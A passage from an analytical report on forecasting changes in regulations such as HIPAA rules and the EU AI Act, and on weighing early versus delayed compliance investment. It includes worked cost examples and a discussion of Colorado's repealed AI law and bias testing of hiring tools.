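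Their main example was medical software. In January 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft rule on what electronic health records had to do before doctors and hospitals could claim a share of $23 billion in incentives. HHS issued the final version on 28 July, and applications opened on 1 January 2011. Developers that waited for the final text had five months to change their software, get it certified and install it, while any that built everything in the draft would have written code for requirements that HHS later removed.

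### Why drafts change

To develop the method, the three compared the draft and final versions of the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers how hospitals and insurers protect electronic patient data. They sorted the reasons HHS gave for the changes into ten groups, and later did the same for the health-records rule.

| Reason for the change | Security Rule | Health-records rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
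| Ambiguity | 14 | 14 | Nobody could tell whether a duty to secure "workstations" covered laptops |
| Format and organization | 5 | 2 | HHS renumbered the sections |
| Named technologies | 4 | 2 | The draft listed the permitted access controls |
| Unsuitable for the field | 4 | 6 | Record software would have had to submit insurance claims, which other software does |
| Conflict | 2 | 2 | The categories for smokers differed from those of another health agency |
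| Lack of resources | 3 | 5 | Developers couldn't build a log of routine disclosures in time |
| Over-regulation | 3 | 4 | A rural doctor whose only employee was a spouse would have needed a procedure for dismissing staff |
| Change in another rule | 1 | 2 | A companion rule began to require educational material for patients |
| Redundancy | 11 | 0 | Two requirements both dealt with clearing staff to see records |
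| Unknown | 17 | 5 | HHS added "modify" to a list of functions without saying why |

They also sorted HHS's changes into eight kinds: removing a requirement, adding one, broadening one, spelling one out, making one optional, introducing a term, inserting a cross-reference and moving text. Removal was the most common, with 21 cases in each rule. That was half of all changes to the health-records rule.

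### Five warning signs in the wording

The framework turns these findings into five signs that a requirement may change. The most productive sign is ambiguity. For each requirement, the engineer asks who must act, what the terms mean, how to do the task and what happens if something goes wrong. If the answers aren't in the draft, nobody can turn the requirement into software, and the agency will probably have to clarify it. For example, the draft health-records rule required a hashing algorithm, which detects altered data, of "SHA-1 or higher", but didn't specify who decides what counts as higher. The final version referred to a federal standard.

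If a draft rule repeatedly refers to a concept without naming it, the final rule is likely to define a term for it. The draft Security Rule kept mentioning the "entities designated in" one of its sections, and the final version called them "covered entities". Using several terms for the same thing also suggests that the wording will change. The draft used "health information", "data" and "information" interchangeably, and HHS replaced them with a single defined term.

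A fourth sign that a provision will change is that it names specific technologies. The draft Security Rule required hospitals to choose from a list of access controls, which granted access to particular people, to everyone in a role such as nurse, or according to the circumstances of the request. Commenters objected that any better method invented later would be illegal until HHS updated the list. The final rule dropped the list and required policies that limit access to people with the right to see the data. A hospital that had already worked out who needed which records could still use that work, whatever software it had bought.

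The last sign that a detail may change is that a broader duty already covers it. The draft required procedures for controlling access and separate procedures for controlling visitors' access, and HHS removed the visitor requirement.

The signs show where a text may change, but not what the new text will be. An agency can resolve an ambiguity by explaining the requirement or by deleting it.

### How well the predictions did

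The team spent 15 hours marking the draft health-records rule and another 20 comparing it with the final version. They report that three-quarters of their predictions were right, an accuracy of 0.75. Precision, the share of flagged statements that changed, was 0.64. Recall, the share of changed statements they had flagged, was only 0.21.

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to change | 9 (or 11) | 5 |
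| Expected to stay the same | 33 | 104 |

Maxwell and colleagues report 9 correct predictions of change in the results section and appendix, but 11 in a table and part of the discussion. The reported precision and recall fit 9, as does their tally of kinds of change, which adds up to 42 (9 predicted plus 33 missed). With 11, precision would be 0.69 and recall 0.25. Accuracy is 0.75 either way.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most of the rule didn't change. Predicting no change anywhere would have been right for 109 of 151 statements (72 percent), or 109 of 153 (71 percent) with the higher count. Fifteen hours of work therefore improved on that prediction by three or four percentage points.

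About 64 percent of the 14 flagged statements changed, compared with 24 percent (33 of 137) of those the team expected to stay the same. With so few flagged statements, their true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 84 percent, but even 40 is well above 24. The absence of a flag was much less informative, because 28 percent of all statements changed, so an unflagged statement was only slightly less likely to change than one picked at random. A developer could reasonably hold back work on a flagged requirement, but should not treat the others as settled.

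The test covered only part of the method. Ten of the 14 predictions were based on ambiguity in the rule, and seven of those were right. The other four were based on named technologies, and two of those were right. The remaining three signs produced no predictions. Two of them concern duplication, which had explained 11 changes to the Security Rule but none to this one.

The scoring also took some judgment. HHS added very similar lists of data fields to two requirements, one on patient lists and one on reminder lists, but the team scored its prediction for the first as right and its prediction for the second as wrong. The team also counted the hashing requirement twice, as a correct prediction about ambiguity and a wrong one about named technology.

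### Why the method missed so much

Both false alarms about technology came from requirements that named a standard. HHS kept LOINC and SNOMED, two vocabularies that give laboratory tests and diagnoses the same codes everywhere, because hospitals can't easily exchange records written in different codes. A list of access controls limits what a hospital does on its own computers and does little to help others. But HHS did remove two named protocols for sending data between systems, so a requirement's purpose isn't a perfect guide to whether it will last.

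The other three false alarms were ambiguities that HHS left in the text. For instance, the final rule still required software to receive laboratory results in a "structured format" without defining one. HHS agreed that the wording on patient reminders was unclear and pointed to another law for the answer.

Most of the 33 unforeseen changes had causes outside the rule's wording, such as developers being unable to build a feature in time or a different program already doing the job. Recognizing these causes requires knowledge of the industry. Eight of the 42 changes were additions, and nobody can flag a requirement before it is written. The team acknowledges that the five signs don't fully answer whether engineers can predict changes. Swire had been a senior official when HHS drafted the Security Rule, so a team without that experience might do worse.

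### Base rates and public comments

Larger datasets now give a better starting point than one rule from 2010. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match proposed and final provisions from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 57 percent of the proposed provisions survived, some with modifications, and the paper's counts imply that only 49 percent were unchanged. Agencies also added roughly as many new provisions as they dropped.

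*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) found a similar pattern in 29 rulemakings of the US Environmental Protection Agency, where 48 percent of 12,243 proposed duties stayed the same. Fan and Yao count fewer than 2 percent as dropped, compared with 43 percent in the larger dataset, probably because their software more readily matched rewritten duties to the originals. By either count, a company that expects any given provision of a US draft to survive word for word will be wrong about half the time.

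Maxwell and colleagues hoped that public comments would reveal the changes their signs missed. Fan and Yao found only mild support for this. The agency revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the others. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Comments may therefore be more useful for identifying a contested rule than for identifying the paragraph that will change. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 percent of the duties, so most revisions affected text that no one had commented on. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it.

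Comments sometimes show what the new text will look like. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the provisions that agencies had modified or added, and found that agencies used the commenter's own wording in 11 percent of the modified provisions and 26 percent of the added ones.

### The AI Act as an illustration

The AI Act can illustrate how the five signs work on an AI law, but it can't validate them, because the signs came from US draft rules rather than enacted law, and anyone applying them now already knows which articles changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed 36 of the act's 113 articles, so predicting no change for every article would have been right 68 percent of the time.

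The table compares the act as adopted in 2024 with the July 2026 amendments. A hit is a flagged part that changed, a false alarm is a flagged part that didn't, and a miss is a change that none of the signs pointed to.

| Part of the 2024 act | Warning sign | What the amendment did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety component" | Ambiguity | Defined a safety function by its purpose | Hit |
| "Sufficient" AI literacy | Ambiguity | Replaced it with a duty to support staff's learning | Hit |
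| "Reasonably expected" help for a company that turns a system into a high-risk one | Ambiguity | Listed the documents and access the original provider owes | Hit |
| Small and medium-sized enterprises | Repeated, undefined | Added a definition | Hit |
| Fundamental rights assessment, alongside the GDPR's impact assessment | Duplication | Let companies reuse parts of one in the other | Hit |
| Overlap with product-safety laws | Duplication | Moved machinery to its own law, left most others | Partial hit |
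| Registration of listed systems that the provider considers not high-risk | Detail under a broader duty | Dropped two entries from the form | Hit |
| Binding template for monitoring plans | Detail under a broader duty | Replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template | Hit |
| Definition of "AI system" | Ambiguity | No change | False alarm |
| "Effective" human oversight | Ambiguity | No change | False alarm |
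| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Named technology | No change | False alarm |
| Start dates of the high-risk duties | None | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Miss |
| Banned practices | None | Added two bans | Miss |
| Supervision | None | Gave the EU's AI Office sole authority over some systems | Miss |
| Relief for smaller firms | None | Extended it to somewhat larger ones | Miss |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | None | Let more companies use it | Miss |
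| Regulatory sandboxes | None | Postponed the national ones to August 2027, allowed an EU one | Miss |

### Where the signs worked

The clearest correct prediction is the change to "safety component". AI built into certain regulated products counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the 2024 text didn't explain what a safety function was. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the amendment that the old definition had not given providers the clarity they needed. Under the new definition, software that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that only shortens the wait doesn't unless its failure could endanger someone. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), which tested a tool for classifying AI systems, lists "safety component" among the act's loosely defined terms.

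The sign pointed to the AI literacy article, which did change, but for a different reason. An engineer would have asked who decides what level of literacy is sufficient, while lawmakers said they were mainly concerned about the burden on smaller companies, which falls under over-regulation.

The overlap between the AI Act and product laws was visible early. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024), published weeks after the act, relayed a complaint that lawmakers had not fully coordinated it with the law on medical devices. Lawmakers later moved machinery out of the act, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Makers of medical devices stay under the act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the act's duties can be relaxed where a product law already protects people equally well.

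The registration change fits the fifth sign well. If a provider decides that a system on the act's sensitive list isn't high-risk, it must still register the system, but it no longer has to enter a summary of its reasons or the countries where it offers the system. The provider already has to document its assessment, which the authorities can ask to see.

### False alarms and misses

The table understates the false alarms, because a fair test would also count the dozens of vague words in the act that the amendment didn't touch. For example, participants in the classification study also struggled with "direct interaction with natural persons", which didn't change. The Commission had dealt with questions about "AI system" through guidelines, much as HHS had pointed to another law. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), from an Irish research centre, lists prohibited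 systems, both groups of high-risk systems and general-purpose models as areas of possible legal uncertainty. Those areas cover most of the act, so a company couldn't have waited for clarity on all of them.

The amendment went against the fourth sign by adding an annex that names types of AI, including expert systems, generative AI and agentic AI, so that authorities can record which ones each assessment body is competent to check. The Commission can update the annex without a new law, and one of its codes covers emerging technologies that the others don't. This list will probably last longer than the one in the draft Security Rule because it has a built-in way to change.

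The framework doesn't predict most of the changes that companies noticed. The high-risk dates moved mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready, a lack of resources that a reader can't detect from the wording. The new bans cover AI that makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks a ban if it designs a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that uses a system but doesn't provide it breaks a ban only if it does so to make such material. Lawmakers attributed the bans to technological and social developments since 2024, which fit none of the framework's ten groups.

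The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand documents and impose fines. Providers of high-risk systems under its authority will report serious incidents to it instead of a national authority. In a crosswalk, that changes the recipient of the report but not the evidence behind it.

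Relief for small firms now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, as Orrick explains. These companies can use simplified documentation and face lower maximum fines. The 2024 act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Other providers and companies that deploy AI may now do so if it is strictly necessary and they follow the same safeguards.

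According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendment didn't suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

### Signals outside the text

Published drafts revealed most of the changes that could not be predicted from the wording of the original rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces where each amendment came from. The relief for mid-sized firms was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and hardly changed afterwards. The new bans were not in that proposal, but the Council and the Parliament both included versions of them in their positions four months before the law took effect.

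Disagreement between the institutions was a sign that the text would change, but it didn't always show where it would end up. The Commission wanted to drop companies' literacy duty, the Parliament wanted to soften it, and the final text closely follows the Parliament's wording. The Commission and the Council proposed six extra months for marking AI-generated content, the Parliament proposed three, and negotiators settled on four. The Commission had also wanted the high-risk dates to depend on its own later finding that the standards were ready. Once the Council and the Parliament had both rejected this, fixed dates were fairly predictable.

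Elections can end even a clearly worded rule. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, and Trump repealed it six months later.

Priorities can also shift long after a final rule. HHS has since proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification program for health records and revising seven more, according to the National Law Review. One stated aim is to move towards FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health data, which no one could have predicted from the 2010 draft.

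Pending cases and earlier judgments on the same question help predict how a court will rule. Court rulings have struck down two clearly worded data-transfer schemes because of US surveillance law, so a company has reason to rate the current one as less secure than its wording suggests.

Lobbying is harder to follow. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final US rules. It also cites a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's reply to a trade association is therefore weak evidence that it will change the rule. Fan and Yao write that revisions may also result from other forces, such as White House review, an agency's own second thoughts, legal deadlines and the threat of lawsuits. Some of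 these leave public records, such as the list of meetings with outside groups published by the White House office that reviews draft rules.

A company can find out which of these signals help by testing its own forecasts. The person who maintains the crosswalk can record the estimated chance that each provision will change within a year, along with the reason for the estimate, and check the entries twelve months later. If half of the provisions rated at 20 percent have changed, the company is giving too much weight to signs that a provision will stay the same.

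## Deciding what to build before a rule is final

Forecasting a rule change is useful only if it affects what a company builds and when. In 2025 and 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties forced many companies to make that decision. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The July 2026 amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union explains in the amendment's preamble that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date risked significantly raising companies' costs.

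### How much warning companies had

The first signs came more than a year before the old deadline. In April 2025, the standards bodies missed their first due date, and that same month *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of the standards, already proposed adjusting the act's deadlines. By August the bodies had missed a second date. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the act, according to the trade association for assessment companies, quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

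The Commission proposed the delay in November. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the proposal already set 2 December 2027 as the latest date for the rules to start applying to stand-alone systems, and lawmakers turned that deadline into a fixed date. The remaining steps took eight months. The political agreement came on 7 May (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

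| Date | Step | Time left before 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the delay | Eight and a half months |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position | Four months |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree | Twelve weeks |
| 29 June 2026 | Council gives final approval | Five weeks |
| 24 July 2026 | Official Journal publishes the law | Nine days |

These signals were more useful to companies that needed less time to prepare. A company that needed six months had to start by 2 February, when it had little more than the Commission's proposal to go on. One that needed ten weeks could wait for the political agreement with little risk.

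Many companies seem to have waited. Deloitte's *survey AI Act*, a survey of 500 managers in Germany, found that only a minority were already working intensively on the new law. *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, January 2026) reported that the proposed delay was slowing companies' investment in compliance. Experts also warned that early movers were gaining an advantage, so companies might be better off preparing anyway.

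### What early and late movers had spent

Nobody has a reliable total for either group. European Commission staff conceded in their *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that there were "no reliable calculations" of compliance costs, because most of the act did not apply yet. To fill the gap, they surveyed companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to meet some of the act's requirements early, and received 44 responses in September 2025.

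A fifth of survey respondents expected compliance to cost at least 80 percent more without harmonised standards, 13 percent expected it to cost 50 to 80 percent more, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent more. The others gave no figure. From these answers, the staff estimated that a delay would avoid an average cost increase of 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU.

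That average is probably too low for the companies that answered. It matches the result of assigning 80, 65 and 35 percent to the three groups and zero to everyone who gave no figure. Leaving out those who gave no figure raises the average to about 57 percent. Both averages reflect the expectations of respondents who chose to take part.

The survey does include some money companies had already spent on AI literacy. The duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough had applied since February 2025. More than half of respondents said they had paid extra because they didn't know what the duty required, although they were already training their staff. About 36 percent put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 8 percent at more than €100,000. Lawmakers softened the duty in July 2026. Any money spent on proving that each employee had reached a "sufficient" level went toward evidence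 the act no longer requires, but the training is still useful.

### Where the €400,000 figure came from

Estimates of the cost of a high-risk system can differ by a factor of forty. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the theoretical maximum at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published that year by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to a typical smaller company deploying a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

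Both of the think tank's headline figures come from a study that the research institute CEPS and two consultancies carried out for the Commission. According to DataGuidance, the study estimated compliance costs of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17 percent of the investment in it. Marino and Lane probably took the 17 percent they cite in arguing for automated compliance from the same study.

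CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objects to how the think tank used CEPS's numbers. The €31 billion estimate seems to come from applying 17 percent to all AI investment in Europe, but CEPS's study had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. Correcting this alone reduces the total to about €3 billion. The 17 percent also applies only to companies that do none of the required work already, and most companies at least check whether their systems are accurate.

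The €400,000 figure comes from the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. CEPS estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance is €401,400. A company that already has such a system would not pay most of this, and one that builds it can use it for later products.

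Before CEPS objected, Mueller had already defended counting the cost of a quality system in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Commission staff said counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI already had one. The two sides were describing different companies, since a medical device maker has a quality system and a start-up with twelve employees may not. The 2026 amendment helps such start-ups by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, which the original act reserved for the very smallest. A start-up that bought the full version early may have paid for more than it needed.

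The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* still uses the old figure in its headline and also cites a German AI industry association's estimate of €300,000 a year. A company is better off estimating the cost of the procedures it lacks than using any of these averages.

### The value of waiting

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a standard economic treatment of such decisions, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck show that waiting has value when a company can't recover the money it spends, doesn't know how things will turn out, and can postpone the decision. By waiting, the company keeps the option to invest and learns more before deciding whether to use it.

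*Investment under Uncertainty* gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings an expected profit of $600 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings $773. The company that waits gives up a year's sales but avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost.

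Compliance work often meets the same three conditions. A company can't resell a technical file written to an abandoned template, the draft rule may change, and the duty doesn't start until a fixed date.

Companies don't always behave as this theory suggests. In *Regulatory Uncertainty* (2009), Volker Hoffmann, Thomas Trautmann and Jens Hamprecht studied German power companies under the EU's emissions trading system. Governments set the rules for only a few years at a time, while a power station runs for decades. The companies had good reason to wait, but they still made some investments to secure scarce resources, use assets they already had, and ease pressure from governments and the public.

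The study covers a few companies in one industry, so it can't show how often this happens. The power stations it examines also earn money whatever the rules are. The core of a control is similarly useful under any rules, so the case for investing early is much stronger for the core than for the rule-specific layer.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A company has a hiring tool that will fall under the high-risk duties in 16 months. The rule-specific layer (the technical file, declaration and registration in the required format) costs €20,000. The company estimates a 10 percent chance that lawmakers drop the duties, a 40 percent chance that lawmakers or standards bodies change the requirements enough that it must redo the layer, and a 50 percent chance that nothing important changes.

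If it builds now, it pays €20,000 and has a 40 percent chance of paying again:

€20,000 + 0.4 × €20,000 = €28,000

If it waits, it pays nothing if the duty disappears. Otherwise it has to hurry, and hurried work costs 25 percent more:

0.9 × €25,000 = €22,500

Waiting saves €5,500 on average, but a company that waits might miss the deadline and lose sales while it finishes the paperwork. If waiting adds a 5 percent chance of losing €110,000, the expected loss is also €5,500, which cancels the saving.

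The core costs €30,000 and includes regular bias tests, a log of the tool's recommendations, and a trained recruiter who can overrule them. Suppose that each month without the core carries a 2 percent chance of a failure that does €100,000 of damage, and that the core prevents these failures. Each month of delay then adds €2,000 of expected harm, so waiting 16 months adds €32,000.

Waiting gains the company very little. It will need the core anyway, so it saves only the interest on €30,000, about €2,000 at 5 percent a year. The core would pay for itself even if the company threw it away on the day the duty started. The company should therefore build the core now and leave the rule-specific layer until later.

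### When the answer changes

The result for the rule-specific layer depends mostly on the chance of a rebuild and the cost of hurrying. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Changed assumption | Build now | Wait | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €28,000 | €22,500 | Wait, by €5,500 |
| No chance that lawmakers drop the duty | €28,000 | €25,000 | Wait, by €3,000 |
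| A rebuild costs only half as much | €24,000 | €22,500 | Wait, by €1,500 |
| 10% chance of a rebuild | €22,000 | €22,500 | Build, by €500 |
| Hurried work costs 60% more | €28,000 | €28,800 | Build, by €800 |
| Waiting adds a 5% chance of losing €200,000 | €28,000 | €32,500 | Build, by €4,500 |

Waiting is worthwhile here even if the company is certain that the duty will survive, because the main benefit is not having to do the paperwork twice.

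The cost of hurrying depends partly on what other companies do. If most of them wait, they will all want the same specialists in 2027. Companies that the Commission consulted listed the capacity of outside assessment bodies among their difficulties. This matters mainly for biometric systems and AI in regulated products, where a 60 percent premium is plausible. IT Brief UK also warns that organisations that wait may have to pay more to revisit their architecture and suppliers, though the consultancy it quotes has an interest in the warning.

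A company can reduce the premium cheaply by preparing early. Suppose it spends €1,500 now to read the drafts, list the information the file will need and reserve an assessor, and this lowers the premium from 25 to 10 percent. Waiting then costs €1,500 + 0.9 × €22,000 = €21,300, which is €1,200 less than waiting without preparing.

The duty may never apply to some systems. Under the amendment, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change. If the company thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will be exempt, waiting costs only €10,000. A tool that the company retrains every month probably can't count on this exemption, because any significant design change makes all the duties apply. The exemption could also discourage improvements, since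 a provider might hesitate to fix a biased model if the fix counted as a significant change.

The advice to build the core first is harder to overturn. If waiting saves only €2,000 in interest, building first is better when the core prevents more than €125 of harm a month. If there is also a 40 percent chance that the company will have to rebuild the whole core, for example because it replaces the model, waiting saves €14,000, and the core has to prevent more than €875 of harm a month for building first to be better.

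The conclusion also changes if the company will soon retire the tool. The core takes 15 months to pay for itself, so if the tool has only a year left, the core would cost €30,000 and prevent €24,000 of harm. The company would do better to choose a cheaper safeguard or retire the tool sooner.

Much of the harm falls on people outside the company, such as qualified applicants whom the tool rejects. If the company bears a quarter of the harm and counts only its own losses, the core is worth €500 a month to it. With a 40 percent chance of a rebuild, it would then wait, even though building now would be better for everyone overall. This is one reason to have a legal duty, and it is also why a company should count harm to outsiders in this calculation.

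### Guessed probabilities

One objection to this calculation is that it makes a guess look precise, because nobody knows whether the chance of a rebuild is 40 percent. A manager who wants to wait can choose numbers that make waiting look better.

The company can instead work out how high the chance of a rebuild would have to be to change the decision. If that chance is r, building now has an expected cost of €20,000 × (1 + r), while waiting costs €22,500, so the two are equal when r is 12.5 percent. Waiting is cheaper at both 30 and 50 percent, so the company doesn't have to choose between them. It only has to judge whether the chance is clearly above 12.5 percent. About half the provisions in US draft rules change before the final version, so the chance for an early draft could easily exceed that, although many of those changes would not force a full rebuild.

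Break-even values also show which disagreements could change the decision. If the legal team puts the chance of a rebuild at 20 percent and the engineers put it at 60, they can stop arguing, since both figures lead to the same choice. It is still worth arguing about whether the tool's largest customer would leave after a missed deadline, because the answer could change that choice.

Two modest errors together can reverse the result, even if neither would alone. Waiting is still cheaper if the chance of a rebuild is 20 percent or if hurried work costs 40 percent more. If both are true, building now costs €24,000 and waiting costs €25,200. The company should therefore test its estimate by changing its two least certain numbers together.

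The break-even calculation is less useful when the possible loss is very large. If missing the deadline could cost €1 million, the break-even chance is 0.55 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 1 percent one. In that case the company should probably treat the extra €5,500 as insurance and build early.

### Building while the standards are unfinished

The chance of having to rebuild a control now varies a lot across the high-risk duties. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to every sector and supporting compliance with Article 17, the act's rule on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became a harmonised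 standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Companies can therefore expect a gap of some months between a finished text and its legal effect.

The European Parliament's October timeline lists the other standards as still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the status of each in July, which helps a company decide what to build first.

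| Subject | Stage in July 2026 | Sensible step now |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, and harmonised since October | Build the procedures and the paperwork |
| Risk management, cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July | Do the work and keep the records in a simple format |
| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August | Start logging and decide the final fields later |
| Bias, data quality | With the Commission, consultation expected in September | Run the tests and wait with the report template |

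Companies outside the drafting committees may find it hard to judge how much a draft will still change. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the process is more open, a company can at least compare each new draft with the last and count the changes that would have forced it to redo work.

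A harmonised standard is also optional. A company can show in other ways that it complies, so a missing standard makes compliance harder but doesn't excuse the company from it. Machinery makers' AI duties will move to the machinery law, but they can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until that law has its own, which gives them some extra certainty.

A decision to wait needs an end date. If the hiring-tool company needs nine months for the rule-specific layer, it has to start by 2 March 2027 to be ready on 2 December, even if the standards on risk management and bias are still drafts. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that lawmakers only gained time and left the act's main problems in place, so a second postponement is possible. But in the preamble to the amendment, lawmakers asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid one.

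The break-even method also applies to betting on another delay. If the company skips its start date and another delay comes, it saves about €8,000, the expected cost of a rebuild. If no delay comes, it misses the deadline and loses €110,000. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of another delay is above 93 percent.

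## When a legal duty is repealed or rules conflict

Companies that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 AI law never had to comply with it. The state moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Then, on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The old act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new one drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Employers that had set up bias tests for Colorado had to decide what to do with them.

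The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 and mostly regulates what companies tell people. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, summarizes the main duties. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology in a decision about, for example, a job, a home or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the outcome and the technology's part in it. They can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company has 60 days to fix a violation unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

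### Four checks before dropping a control

Before dropping a control, a company should check whether any rule now forbids the control, because a prohibition can settle the matter. It should then look for other duties that support keeping it. The crosswalk lists the laws of other jurisdictions, but few crosswalks include customer contracts, ordinary liability for harm, or promises on the company's website, which may also support a control. Finally, the company should consider how much harm the control still prevents and what it would cost to restart.

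| What the checks find | Choice |
|---|---|
| A rule forbids all or part of the control | Stop that part and keep the rest |
| Another law, a contract or a promise still requires it | Keep what that source requires |
| No duty remains, but the control prevents more harm than it costs | Shrink it to its core |
| It prevents little harm now, but the duty may return and restarting is expensive | Pause it and archive the parts |
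| None of these | Retire it |

The cost of restarting is the easiest to overlook. Suppose bias tests cost $1,500 a month to run and $40,000 to rebuild, and the company estimates a 50% chance that it will need them again within a year. Running them for the year costs $18,000. Scrapping them has an expected cost of 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000, so the company should keep them even if they prevent no harm.

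Archiving the test code, data definitions and past results changes the result. If this costs the company $2,000 and cuts the cost of restarting to $12,000, pausing has an expected cost of $2,000 + 0.5 × $12,000 = $8,000. That is $10,000 less than running the tests, so the tests are worth running only if they prevent more than about $830 of harm a month, including harm to rejected applicants. A pause also leaves a gap in the results, which the company can fill later only if it has kept the applicants' records.

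Whoever makes the decision should write it down on the day. For the notice that Colorado's old act required, the entry might read:

*On 1 June 2026 the head of compliance retired the 90-day notice to Colorado's attorney general. The repeal ended the duty, and no other law, contract or public promise requires the notice. The bias test behind it continues. Review this decision when Colorado publishes its final rules.*

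Such an entry could hurt the company in court if the reasons in it are bad, and a lawyer may worry about that. But a company that can't explain why it stopped a safety measure will probably look worse. A successor can also see from the entry's last sentence when to reopen the question.

### Measuring bias

Suppose the employer uses one hiring tool in Denver, New York and Paris, and the tool selects 40 percent of men and 28 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The law treats calculating that ratio differently from changing it.

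Employers and developers in the US still have plenty of legal reasons to test hiring tools for bias. New York City requires a yearly audit, and rejected applicants can sue under federal and state discrimination law. Sun Media reports that Colorado's new act divides liability in discrimination cases involving these tools between developer and deployer according to fault. An employer with dated test results can more easily show that a flaw came from the developer, and a developer can show that the employer used the tool in a way the developer had warned against.

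Some companies prefer not to test for discrimination, because a ratio of 0.70 followed by months of inaction is useful evidence for an applicant's lawyer. Under US employment law, an applicant can also win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice that discriminates less. Skipping the test doesn't remove the risk, though, because the lawyer can obtain the hiring records and calculate the ratio, and the employer would then learn about the problem later than if it had run the test itself.

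In the EU, the employer can compare men and women fairly easily because sex isn't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but comparing ethnic groups is harder because ethnicity is on the list. Companies that rely on the AI Act's wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be good enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other companies, delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed it. The permission covers only the use of the data, and equality law determines whether the employer may then treat groups differently.

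### Correcting bias

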